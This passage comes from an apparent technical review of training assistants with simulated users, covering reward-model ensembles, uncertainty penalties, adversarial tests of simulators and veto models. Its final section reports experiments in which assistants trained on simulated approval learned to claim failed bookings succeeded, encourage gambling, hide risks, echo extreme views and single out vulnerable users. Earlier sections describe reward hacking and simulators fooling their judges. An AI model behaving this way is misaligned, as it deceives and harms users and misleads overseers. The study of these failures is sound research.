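| C | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 |

Ranking by the mean puts B above A, although one rater rates B as poor. Ranking by the minimum or with the penalty puts A above B. All three methods rank C first, because the raters make the same mistake about it and there is no disagreement to penalise.

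GRPO compares rewards within a group, which limits what a penalty can do. If A, B and C formed a group of three, the mean alone would give them advantages of −0.93, −0.46 and +1.39. With the penalty, the advantages are −0.51, −0.89 and +1.40. The penalty corrects the order of A and B, but training still reinforces C about as strongly as before. A penalty also cancels out if it is equal for every response in the group. This happens when a request is so unfamiliar that the raters are equally unsure about all the responses, whereas a filter could skip such a request.

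The right $\lambda$ depends on the rating scale. B's mean is 0.05 higher than A's and its variance is 0.10 higher, so their order changes at $\lambda=0.5$. If the raters used a scale from 0 to 100, the means would be 100 times larger and the variances 10,000 times larger, and the order would change at $\lambda=0.005$. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead, which grows in proportion to the ratings.

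The raters also need a common zero point. If the third rater scored everything 0.7 lower than the others, the minimum would always be that rater's score, and the other two would have no influence. Reward models are prone to this because they learn from comparisons, which determine only the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. With simulated users who rate from 1 to 5, a team could subtract each rater's average for the group of conversations from that rater's scores before combining them.

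All of this assumes that the raters are estimating the same thing. If the three raters represent different kinds of users, B greatly pleases two of them and disappoints the third. The mean is then a fair estimate of average satisfaction, and using the minimum protects the least satisfied users. Penalising the variance would steer the assistant towards responses that nobody minds, even where it could learn to give each kind of user what they want.

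### What reward-model ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues tested the three formulas on reward models, without simulated users. Following the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained much smaller ones on its labels. Each ensemble had five small models, trained on identical data with different random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

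They first used the ensembles for best-of-N selection, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With clean labels, all three formulas raised the true score of the chosen answer by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model. With the flipped labels, the gain was up to about 75% (70% in the abstract). Selecting by the mean still led to overoptimisation with flipped labels, as the true score eventually fell when the number of answers grew. This did not happen with the minimum or the variance penalty.

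Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method related to GRPO that trains a second model to predict rewards. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a weak penalty (coefficient 0.01) for drifting from the original model stopped it without a noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which also prevented much of the real improvement. An ensemble therefore let the assistant move further from the original model before its quality suffered.

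The deliberate errors in this experiment were random flips, which don't teach reward models a consistent preference for the wrong thing. A simulated user that favours long answers would have been a harder test. The ensemble members also shared a pretrained model, so they may have had common faults that the 7-billion-parameter model lacked. The experiment can't separate these shared faults from other errors.

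Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared faults directly, using human preference labels and three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation, and writing summaries that agree with a news article. They compared two kinds of five-model ensemble. In a fine-tune ensemble, all members start from the same pretrained model. In a pretrain ensemble, each member starts from a model pretrained with a different random seed.

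Both kinds of ensemble did better than single reward models, and pretrain ensembles did better than fine-tune ensembles. When one reward model picked the best response, models with the same pretraining seed also rated its pick too highly compared with models that had a different seed. This gap remained as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

Even the pretrain ensembles didn't fix every fault. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Summarisers trained for quality wrote too much, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote too little, presumably because a very short summary contains few claims that could be wrong. In one example, all the reward models gave a high score to a long reply that, like response C, didn't answer the question.

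Coste and colleagues found that the minimum worked about as well as the variance penalty, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it inferior to the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. One possible reason is that the minimum uses only one rater's score, so one unfairly low score is enough to discourage a good response. A penalty on the spread is probably the safer first choice, since it did reasonably well in both studies.

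For a team using language models as simulated users, the closest equivalent of a pretrain ensemble is a set of models from different developers. One model given several persona descriptions is probably less diverse than even a fine-tune ensemble.

### How many independent raters an ensemble contains

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. Suppose $J$ judges score the same responses, each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the error in their mean score and the expected disagreement between them (the variance of their scores around the mean) are then

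$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right),\qquad \mathbb E[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The second formula also assumes that no judge is consistently more generous than another on a given prompt. With three judges and $\sigma^2=1$, uncorrelated errors give a disagreement of 0.67 and an error variance of 0.33. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.07 and the error variance rises to 0.93. A team watching only the disagreement would think that its judges had become more reliable, even though the error variance had nearly tripled.

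The same assumptions give the number of independent judges that would be as accurate as the ensemble:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

In Afrin and Shihab's test with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1.8.

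The figure of 1.5 is uncertain because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, not against true quality. If that judge makes random errors, they look like errors shared by the whole ensemble, which then seems less diverse than it is. If the judge shares the ensemble's biases, those biases disappear from the calculation and the ensemble seems more diverse than it is. Afrin and Shihab compared two reference judges from different model families, whose scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The choice of reference judge could therefore change the result completely on open-ended prompts, which are closer to what simulated users rate.

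They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Three scores of 0.90 could mean that response C deserves 0.90 and all the judges are right, or that it deserves 0.20 and each judge overrated it by 0.70. No formula for combining the scores can distinguish the two cases, because its inputs are the same in both.

Selecting the best-scoring response then makes shared errors worse. If $v$ is the variance of the mean score's error and the errors rarely take extreme values, choosing the best-scoring of $K$ responses overstates its quality by at most about $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average. Going from 4 responses to 64 multiplies this limit by 1.73. To offset this increase, the team would have to cut $v$ to a third of its value. Adding judges would not be enough, because when their errors have a correlation of 0.56, averaging any number of them cuts $v$ by at most 44% compared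 with using one.

Afrin and Shihab compared the formulas on 120 maths problems with known answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five judges scored them. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty each selected a correct answer on 13 problems, the plain mean on 12, and the best single judge on 9. The one-problem difference between the penalty and the mean is weak evidence about which is better. The small model's answers were also correct only 3% of the time, and selecting from 32 answers is a much milder test than selecting from 12,500, where Coste and colleagues saw the mean fail. Averaged over all possible choices of judges, using five instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

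### Correcting the raters during training

Lowering an uncertain reward discourages a response without finding out whether it was good. *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes UGDA, a method that instead uses the uncertainty to improve an ensemble of reward models. UGDA selects responses the assistant wrote during training, based on how much the reward models disagree about each response and how strongly it influences the assistant's updates. It then gives the selected responses new reward labels, trains the ensemble on them and retrains the assistant with the improved ensemble.

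This addresses distribution shift directly, because the reward models learn from the kind of responses they now have to score. Sun and colleagues report that a few selected samples were enough to improve the assistant and beat earlier methods. They collected no new human preferences, which keeps the method cheap, but the new labels can repeat an error that the labelling models already make.

A team that can afford some human labels could use the same selection to choose which conversations people label. Influence would matter more than disagreement for catching a response like C, on which the raters agree but which pushes the assistant hard in the wrong direction. Disagreement alone may be a poor guide to what people should label. Afrin and Shihab cite Gleave and Irving (2022), an earlier study of language reward models in which choosing examples by ensemble disagreement did no better than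 choosing them at random.

### Does a cautious starting point help?

Many teams train an assistant in two stages, first on fixed preference data and then with reinforcement learning. It seems natural to keep the assistant close to the original model in the first stage, so that it enters the second in territory the reward model knows. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this made later reward hacking worse. (Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting the rater's errors.)

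They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version on maths problems with reinforcement learning, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. Whenever the reward had grown more than the model's real accuracy, they recorded the difference, and they summed these differences over training. The total was 31.1 for $\beta=0.31$, 43.0 for $\beta=1.00$ and 145.8 for $\beta=2.38$. The reward models' disagreement also rose with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09.

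The evidence for a causal effect is weak. Three results fall in a given order by chance one time in six, so the paper's claim of statistical significance can't be right. The strength of the drift penalty in the second stage also depended on $\beta$, so the three runs differed in both stages.

The measure of damage also has a problem. Its total leaves out negative gaps, where accuracy grew more than the reward, and most of the gaps were negative. In the run with the smallest $\beta$, the gap reached minus three million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting accuracy of almost zero.

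The evidence does not support the proposed explanation, which is that a large $\beta$ makes the model's responses less varied, so that it has fewer ways to improve and finds the reward models' faults sooner. Entropy, a measure of this variety, was nearly the same for the three models, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the proof in the appendix shows it rising with $\beta$, not falling.

None of this shows that a cautious first stage protects the second, so a team should not count on it. The result is also not direct evidence about uncertainty penalties, because Sahoo and colleagues used the plain mean of their ensemble as the reward. A weak drift penalty during reinforcement learning did help in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

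### When the simulated user's messages are wrong

An uncertainty penalty on ratings can't correct for a simulated user saying something no real user would, because the raters may still score the assistant's replies accurately and with complete agreement.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how much this can distort training. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the probabilities that real and simulated users give to the possible next messages at turn $i$, summed over all messages. If no single reward is larger in size than $R_{\max}$, then over a conversation of $H$ turns the assistant's expected total reward with real users, $J_{\text{real}}$, and with the simulator, $J_{\text{sim}}$, satisfy

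$$|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

An error at an early turn counts more because it affects every turn that follows. If $\delta$ is the same at each turn, the sum is $3\delta$ for two turns, $15\delta$ for five and $55\delta$ for ten.

This quadratic growth applies when the assistant earns a reward at every turn. Many systems, including the one that Wang and colleagues train, give a single reward at the end. For these, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows only in proportion to the number of turns. The quadratic limit is also loose. With five turns, it exceeds the largest possible difference whenever $\delta$ is above two-thirds, and $\delta$ can be as high as 2. The limit supports keeping simulated conversations short, but a team can't use it to decide how short.

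Suh and colleagues propose branching short simulated continuations from every turn of a real conversation. For example, if a person sent three messages in a logged conversation, the assistant in training reads it up to the third message and writes several replies. The simulator continues each branch for one or two turns, and a judge scores the results. In their own training, however, they branch only from the real opening message, as do Naous and colleagues.

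The most extreme version simulates no user messages and trains the assistant only to write the next reply in a logged conversation. Wang and colleagues show that this creates a different error of the same mathematical form, because the earlier replies in the log came from another assistant. They give the example of a maths tutor trained only on logs of good tutoring. If it makes a small mistake early on, it has had no practice responding to a student confused by that mistake. In their experiments, training with simulated conversations did better than training on fixed logs, and fine-tuning the simulator on conversation logs improved the results further.

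Short continuations fall between these extremes and have some of both problems. If the team has recent conversations between people and its own assistant, it can reduce the second problem by branching from them.

Researchers have tested parts of this idea, but apparently not the whole idea. *UXBench Pro* (2026) includes 150 real conversations that a simulator must continue from an early, middle or late point. It compares the simulated messages with the person's own on meaning, style and feedback to the assistant. This could show whether simulators do better with a longer real history. To find out whether short continuations produce a better assistant, someone would have to train several assistants with different numbers of simulated turns and test them with people.

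Suh and colleagues also suggest a simulator that estimates its uncertainty about the user's next message, citing work on robots and games in which several learned models predict what the environment will do next. They didn't build one, and no one seems to have published a test with users simulated by language models since.

Such a simulator would need a way to compare messages, since two people can make the same complaint in different words. One option is to sort messages into types, such as accepting the answer, complaining or asking something new, and have several simulators predict the type. As with ratings, only disagreement between the simulators is a reason for caution. If they all predict a 50% chance of a complaint, that may mean real users differ. Penalising all unpredictability would favour the predictable users that make role-playing simulators unrealistic.

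The team could subtract the disagreement from the reward, but the assistant might then learn to stop asking useful questions. An open question such as "What is this letter for?" makes the next message harder to predict than "Shall I continue?" does, so it would tend to bring a larger penalty. Ending the simulated conversation when the disagreement gets too high avoids the explicit penalty, but a judge may give a low score to a conversation that breaks off after a question. It may be better to discard these cases from the update and have people continue some of the conversations.

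Suh and colleagues' third proposal is to retrain the simulator on people's conversations with the updated assistant. This resembles an imitation learning method in which an expert keeps responding to the situations a learner gets into. Wang and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues that with this method errors can grow in proportion to the number of steps, whereas they grow with the square of that number when the learner only copies recordings.

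The computing required is modest, since Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter simulator in 120 GPU-hours. But the simulator learned from about 269,000 conversations, so 1,000 new ones would add only 0.4% to its data, and the team would have to give them extra weight to change its behaviour. If the participants also rate their conversations, the team can use a separate part of the new data to check the raters and readjust $\lambda$.

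Most current systems, including *MIMESIS* and that of Wang and colleagues, keep the simulator fixed while the assistant trains. *TRACER* (2026) trains a simulator on conversations that contain its own earlier messages, comparing each one with a real user's conversation. This should help with errors that build up within a conversation. But the assistant is fixed during this training, so the simulator isn't trained on the replies that a changing assistant will write.

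*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the simulator during training. A coding agent such as Claude Code reads the training logs at regular intervals and looks for problems, for example a simulated user who reveals information the assistant should have asked for. The agent can then rewrite the simulated user's instructions, change the rewards or adjust the training settings while the run continues. It can also replace the language model that plays the user with fixed rules in a chosen share of cases. Across three benchmarks and two assistant models, this raised the overall score by 14.7% to 15.0% over the best earlier method.

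The gain comes from all these changes together, and the users in the benchmarks are also simulated. The coding agent works from training logs, so it can notice when a simulated user breaks the rules of the task. But it has no fresh human conversations to show that a plausible-looking user is unrealistic. Users with fixed rules are also more predictable, which risks the overfitting seen in the *LOGIGEN* experiment.

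## Probing a simulated user with adversarial tests

An uncertainty penalty works only if the raters show some doubt, so it misses a simulator's confident errors. A reference set catches the common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If a simulator badly overrates one response in a thousand, a random sample of 200 responses has an 18% chance of containing such a case. A training run with 100,000 responses would contain about 100 of them, even before the assistant learned to produce more.

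In an adversarial test, the team constructs situations where the simulator is likely to make a confident error and the team already knows the correct behavior. For example, if only the wording of a response changes, the simulator's preference should stay the same.

The tests in this table run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Change something irrelevant, such as the wording | Choices change no more often than people's do, and not mostly in one direction |
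| Change something relevant, such as a fact | The simulator prefers the better version about as often as people do, even when it is shorter |
| Compare a better assistant with a worse one | The better one wins clearly more than half of the untied tasks |
| Simulate difficult users | The simulated user stays difficult, and the better assistant still wins |
| Train a disposable assistant against the simulator | Its score on an independent test doesn't fall while its training reward rises |

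### Changes that should not matter

People are not very consistent, so a simulator shouldn't have to be perfectly consistent either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many human ratings used to train language models do not reflect stable preferences. They propose checking whether people answer consistently when they see an item again later, in different words or in a different order, and whether their answers to related items are compatible.

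The rewording check on PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, used three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 281 cases where one person had rated both versions, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave two versions of the same dangerous request about a nuclear reactor ratings of 100 and 0. Three pairs are too few to set a general standard, and they concern harm rather than the quality of a reply, so a team should have people judge some of its own reworded pairs.

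The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose a team pads one response in each of 300 pairs with sentences that add nothing, and the simulator changes its choice in 50 of them. If the changes split evenly, 25 for the padded response and 25 against, they are probably noise, which largely cancels out in training. If 40 favour the padded response and 10 go against it, the simulator has a bias towards length that the assistant can learn. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Running the unchanged pairs twice shows how many changes come from random sampling alone.

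Raters' inconsistency can also be related to the ratings they give. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, and removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this may be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But a team that drops a simulator's inconsistent judgements should check whether doing so changes the average rating.

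The reWordBench benchmark tests reward models with 23 kinds of changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) reproduced it with help from its creators in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. An ordinary reward model chose the better response in 80.6% of pairs on RewardBench but only 60.0% on reWordBench, where guessing would give 50%.

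A simulator can pass a rewording test by paying little attention to the text. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) had simulators write the user's next messages in 89 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, then scored how similar these were to the real messages, from 0 to 100. When they paraphrased the sessions and merged some of the user's turns, their own simulator's score fell from 49 to 45, while the score of a simulator given only a list of the user's goals stayed at about 25. The second simulator's messages were so general that the wording of the conversation hardly affected them.

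### Changes that should matter

Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, offers a way to build pairs of responses in which the better one is known. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. People should check a sample of the rewrites, because they can change more than intended.

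The better answer also needs to be the shorter one in about half of the test pairs. Suppose a simulator picks the better answer 95% of the time when it is longer but only 55% of the time when it is shorter. If the better answer is longer in 90% of the pairs, the simulator scores 91% overall, and its bias toward longer answers is hard to see. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of pairs reveals the bias.

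Crome also pairs two answers to one question with an unrelated question. Neither answer helps with the new question, so they should tie, and a consistent preference suggests a bias towards something like length or formatting. This criterion is less exact for a simulated user, because a person given two useless answers might reasonably prefer the shorter one.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of artificial pairs, keeping those that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about. For a pair that should tie, the loss depends on the difference $\Delta$ between the two rewards:

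$$L_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

This is lowest when $\Delta=0$. (The full loss printed in the paper reverses the sign of this term, which would encourage large differences, so it is probably a misprint.)

Training on these failures helped. The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, including RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons:

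| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% |

Crome wasn't trained on any of reWordBench's changes, so it didn't memorise them. But its accuracy fell by 17 points from one benchmark to the other, about the same as RRM's 18. Its lead over RRM on reworded text therefore comes mostly from its higher accuracy on the original text.

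The improvement was also smallest on conversation, the category closest to what simulated users rate. Across six combinations of base model and training method, Crome beat RRM on safety by 6 to 12 points. On ordinary chat, Crome did slightly worse than RRM in five of the six combinations. On difficult chat, it did better in three and worse in three.

Crome kept its advantage when the reward models were used to select answers. When each model picked the best of 4 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 28% of the time and the ordinary model's pick 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. With 32 answers, there were fewer ties and the figures were 45% and 22%, still a ratio of about two to one. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment with a simulated user's ratings.

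### A better assistant against a worse one

Asking a simulator to compare pairs of responses tests it as a rater. To test it as a conversation partner, a team can have it talk to two assistants, one known to be better than the other, and check whether the better one scores higher.

Kim and colleagues created such assistants from their recorded sessions. In each session, the user had objected to something the coding agent did. They told one version of the same agent to avoid what the user had objected to and another to repeat it. Each version then did the task twice with each simulator.

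A language model judged what share $s$ of the user's goals the agent had met. The researchers adjusted this for the number of messages the user had to send after the opening request, compared with the recorded session:

$$\text{score}=s\times\frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1}$$

If the real user sent 5 messages, an agent that meets 80% of the goals scores 0.60 when the simulated user sends 7 messages and 1.20 when it sends only 3.

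The researchers compared four kinds of simulators, all running on the same language model. They also had a model label the simulators' errors. In this table, a tie counts as half a win, and the last column gives the share of conversations containing each simulator's most common error.

| What the simulator uses | Win rate of the better agent | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| List of goals | 55.1% | Asking for things too early (78%) |
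| List of requirements, revealed one at a time by a terse colleague | 50.6% | Asking for extra work (70%) |
| Script of the user's recorded messages | 55.6% | Letting the agent continue where the real user stepped in (96%) |
| Model of what the user wanted, and when | 66.3% | Asking for extra work (52%) |

Only the last simulator, which Kim and colleagues designed, reliably separated the two agents. The better agent won 52 tasks, lost 23 and tied 14. The scripted simulator often had no message that suited the new situation, so it accepted what the agent did or told the agent to carry on. An assistant trained with this simulator would get little correction for actions that annoy real people.

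The evidence that the new simulator is better than the others is weaker than the evidence that it beats chance. Its lead over the scripted simulator is 10.7 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points assuming their results are independent. The margin may be smaller because both simulators worked on the same tasks. It is also unclear how high the win rate should be, since an agent that avoids one mistake can make others. Testing both agents with real users would show what win rate to expect from a good simulator.

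If the better assistant's true win rate on untied tasks is 60%, a team needs about 190 untied tasks for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the simulator also rates conversations, the team should check whether its ratings favour the better assistant. Kim and colleagues used a separate judge, so they did not test a simulator's ratings.

### Difficult users

Researchers can repeat the same comparison with users who withhold information, change their minds or refuse to accept a correction. *LOGIGEN* includes such users in its training tasks. It labels 2,384 tasks as adversarial, and its hardest tasks include users who are stubborn or hold false beliefs.

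The simulator should keep up the difficult behaviour for about as long as a person would. A simulated user who believes a non-refundable ticket is refundable shouldn't give in at the first polite correction if most people would argue, but it shouldn't argue forever either. When Kim and colleagues showed 16 people simulations of themselves, three said their simulated selves kept insisting on something they themselves would have let go.

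Ratings from simulated users with false beliefs are harder to assess. If the simulator rates an assistant higher for agreeing with a false belief, it may be imitating users accurately, because some real users would do the same. In that case, the test has found a problem with using satisfaction as a reward, and a more realistic simulator would not solve it.

Complicated requests can also break a simulator that works well on simple ones. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* tested its simulator, UserLM-2.0, on tasks with one to seven pieces of information to convey. A conversation counted as valid if the simulator conveyed at least 80% of the information, ended the conversation properly, avoided basic faults such as copying its instructions, and convinced at least one of three detectors that it was human. The share of valid conversations fell from 91% with one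 piece of information to 13% with seven, while the share for real conversations fell only from 88% to 82%. The team's adversarial tests should therefore include tasks as complicated as those in its training data.

There is little evidence on whether passing this test leads to a better assistant. *LOGIGEN* lists more varied personas and unexpected interruptions as next steps but does not test them.

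### Training a disposable assistant

People who design tests can only look for weaknesses they have thought of. Reinforcement learning searches for anything that raises the reward, so a team can look for others by training an assistant it never intends to release and studying what the assistant learns.

For example, *LOGIGEN* trained one agent with a predictable simulated user (sampling temperature 0.1) and another with a more varied one (temperature 1.0). Both agents started from Qwen-32B, without the supervised training that the paper's main models received. The researchers tested them throughout training on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, with either the training simulator, DeepSeek-V3.2, or GPT-4.1 as the user.

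The reward came from a database check. A function $\mathrm{DIFF}$ counts the rows that appear in either the current database or the target one, but not in both. If $\Delta_0$ is the count at the start, the agent's progress after turn $t$ is essentially

$$P_t=1-\frac{\min(\mathrm{DIFF}(s_t,s_{\text{target}}),\Delta_0)}{\Delta_0}$$

and each successful action earns $P_t-P_{t-1}$. For example, if two existing rows need new values, the count starts at 4, because the old and new version of each row both count. Updating one row correctly reduces it to 2 and earns 0.5. An action that breaks a rule of the business earns a penalty instead.

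An agent can't earn this reward by flattering the user, but a simulator that gives too many hints makes the task easier. The database check then correctly records a success that the agent might not achieve with a real customer.

With GPT-4.1 as the user, the low-temperature agent's retail score fell after steps 600 to 700, while the high-temperature agent remained stable or improved despite earning less reward in training.

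*LOGIGEN* shows these results only as curves and mentions no repeated runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its main training runs had no penalty for drifting from the original model, and if this experiment had none either, the agents were unusually free to specialise. The paper's headline result, 79.5% on τ²-Bench for an agent trained at the higher temperature, comes from tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user, so it may not carry over to other users.

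A team could check whether the low-temperature agent was drawing out hints or had only grown used to DeepSeek's way of talking by counting how many details the simulated user volunteers in conversations at step 300 and at step 900. If the number rises with DeepSeek but not with GPT-4.1, the agent is probably drawing out hints. If the number stays the same but the agent increasingly misunderstands GPT-4.1's messages, the agent has probably grown used to DeepSeek's way of talking.

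The disposable run should be longer than the planned one. The researchers would have missed the decline if they had stopped at step 500. The team should save the assistant at regular intervals and score each version with a test that doesn't use the training simulator. People can then read the conversations where the training reward and the independent score differ most.

These conversations may show that the simulator gives away information, accepts poor work, ends the conversation too early, or rewards a style that adds nothing useful. The team can use some of these failures to build new pairs and tasks that improve the simulator, and hold out others to check whether the improvement carries over. Passing shows only that this assistant found no serious weakness in this run, and a more capable assistant may still find one.

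### Training the simulator against a judge

Adversarial methods can also improve the simulator itself. Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, train a generator to produce imitations and a discriminator to tell them from real examples. By 2017, researchers were applying the idea to dialogue. In a user simulator, the generator writes the user's messages and the discriminator tries to tell them from messages by real users.

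Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used a large language model as the discriminator. It sees a person's earlier messages and two replies, one by that person and one by the simulator, and gives a score $s$ from 1 (certain that the real reply is human) to 7 (certain that the simulated one is). The reward is

$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

The score is capped at 5 because the simulator exploited the judge in early experiments. If the judge rates a simulated reply as much more human than the real one, the reply probably exploits a weakness in the judge. The cap reduces the incentive to produce such replies but doesn't remove it, because a score of 5 or more earns 0.67, while a score of 4, which means the judge can't tell which reply is real, earns 0.50.

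The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real reply. In chat conversations, people picked the simulated reply 57% of the time (±5 points). For a simulator trained to match the content of the real replies, the figure was 50%. In Reddit discussions, the two simulators were about equal, at 50% and 52%.

Wang and colleagues treat the 57% as a success, but a perfect imitation would score 50%. People seem to have found the simulated replies slightly more human than the real ones, which the cap was meant to prevent. The simulator may have learned what people expect a human to sound like. Wang and colleagues do warn that the simulator could exploit any blind spots in its judge.

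UserLM-2.0 uses a small discriminator and retrains it every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations and some older ones. When the researchers kept the discriminator fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 steps by writing longer messages and having shorter conversations. They compared several versions using three detectors, one of them trained separately for each simulator. The last column shows the average probability that the separately trained detector assigned to a conversation being real.

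| Reward for sounding natural | Fooled at least one detector | Probability from its own detector |
|---|---|---|
| None, before reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 25.3% |
| None, after reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 6.6% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| AI judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| AI judge, comparing with a real conversation | 24.5% | 1.0% |
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 9.4% |

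Rewarding naturalness with a fixed discriminator or an AI judge made the simulator less natural than not rewarding it. Retraining the discriminator avoided this. But the detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 could recognise it more easily than the version before reinforcement learning. The share of valid conversations still rose from 27.8% to 46.2%, largely because the simulator conveyed more of the task and ended conversations properly more often.

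A team that trains a simulator this way should therefore test it with a new detector, trained on the finished simulator's messages. The discriminator used in training has already shaped the simulator's behaviour, so passing its test is weak evidence that the simulator is realistic.

Both methods train the simulator only to write the user's messages, so its ratings still need separate tests. Neither paper used its simulator to train an assistant, so it is still unknown whether more natural messages produce assistants that serve people better.

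## Using a second model to veto rewarded behaviour

Suppose a customer asks an assistant to book a table, the booking system returns an error, and the assistant replies that the table is booked. The customer can't see the error, so they are pleased. A simulated customer that rates this reply 9 out of 10 is imitating people accurately, because a real customer would probably do the same. But an assistant trained on that rating learns to tell people that failed bookings succeeded.

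Confidence thresholds and ensembles can't catch behaviour that misleads the customer, because raters who see only what the customer sees will all confidently give it high ratings. Comparing these with human ratings doesn't help either, since the behaviour would mislead people in the same way.

A simulated user can also know all the facts and still reward a harmful response. Someone trying to give up gambling may like hearing that one more evening won't hurt. That rating is realistic but a bad training target, as it is when a user rewards agreement with a false belief.

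Unlike the simulated user, a veto model reads the whole conversation, including any error messages hidden from the user, and rejects the conversation as training data if the assistant behaved harmfully.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested veto models in four simulated environments:

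- In therapy-talk, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or smoking, and hopes for approval to carry on.
- In booking-assistance, a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, and the booking tool always fails.
- In action-advice, a user is undecided about doing something harmful for the first time. The simulation then determines whether the user does it, and users who do report a good experience.
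- In political-questions, a user asks for the chatbot's opinion in a way that hints at the user's own.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Another copy of the same model rated its replies from the user's point of view on a scale from 1 to 10, except in action-advice, where GPT-4o-mini did so. The researchers weighted each possible rating $k$ by the probability $P(k)$ that the rater gave it:

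$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{10}k\,P(k)$$

Each round of training treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs down. The other seven-eighths were not used. The training used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs. The updated assistant then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

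In the first experiments, all the simulated users were vulnerable, meaning they gave high ratings to harmful behaviour. This behaviour increased in all four environments, often within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged users' harmful habits. The booking assistant claimed success, talked customers out of booking, or carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In action-advice, the assistant left out the risks of an action, and more users went ahead with it. The political chatbot agreed with even extreme views. Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters developed the same problems.

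The researchers built these weaknesses into the simulation. In therapy-talk, for example, they told the rater that the user wanted approval for the harmful plan. The experiments therefore show how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how often real users would give them, since no real users took part.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Not every real user of a therapy chatbot would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also mixed vulnerable users with users who preferred honest, supportive replies. The assistant received notes about each user, similar to a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The notes described vulnerable users as easily persuaded and the others as independent.

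When 2% of the users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the other 98% appropriately. According to a blog post that shares the study's title, the assistant treated vulnerable users about equally badly whatever their share of the population. The post suggests that the number of examples matters more than the share. In a run with 100,000 conversations, 2% is still 2,000 examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) similarly reports that attackers could change what a model told all its users with a small amount of malicious feedback.

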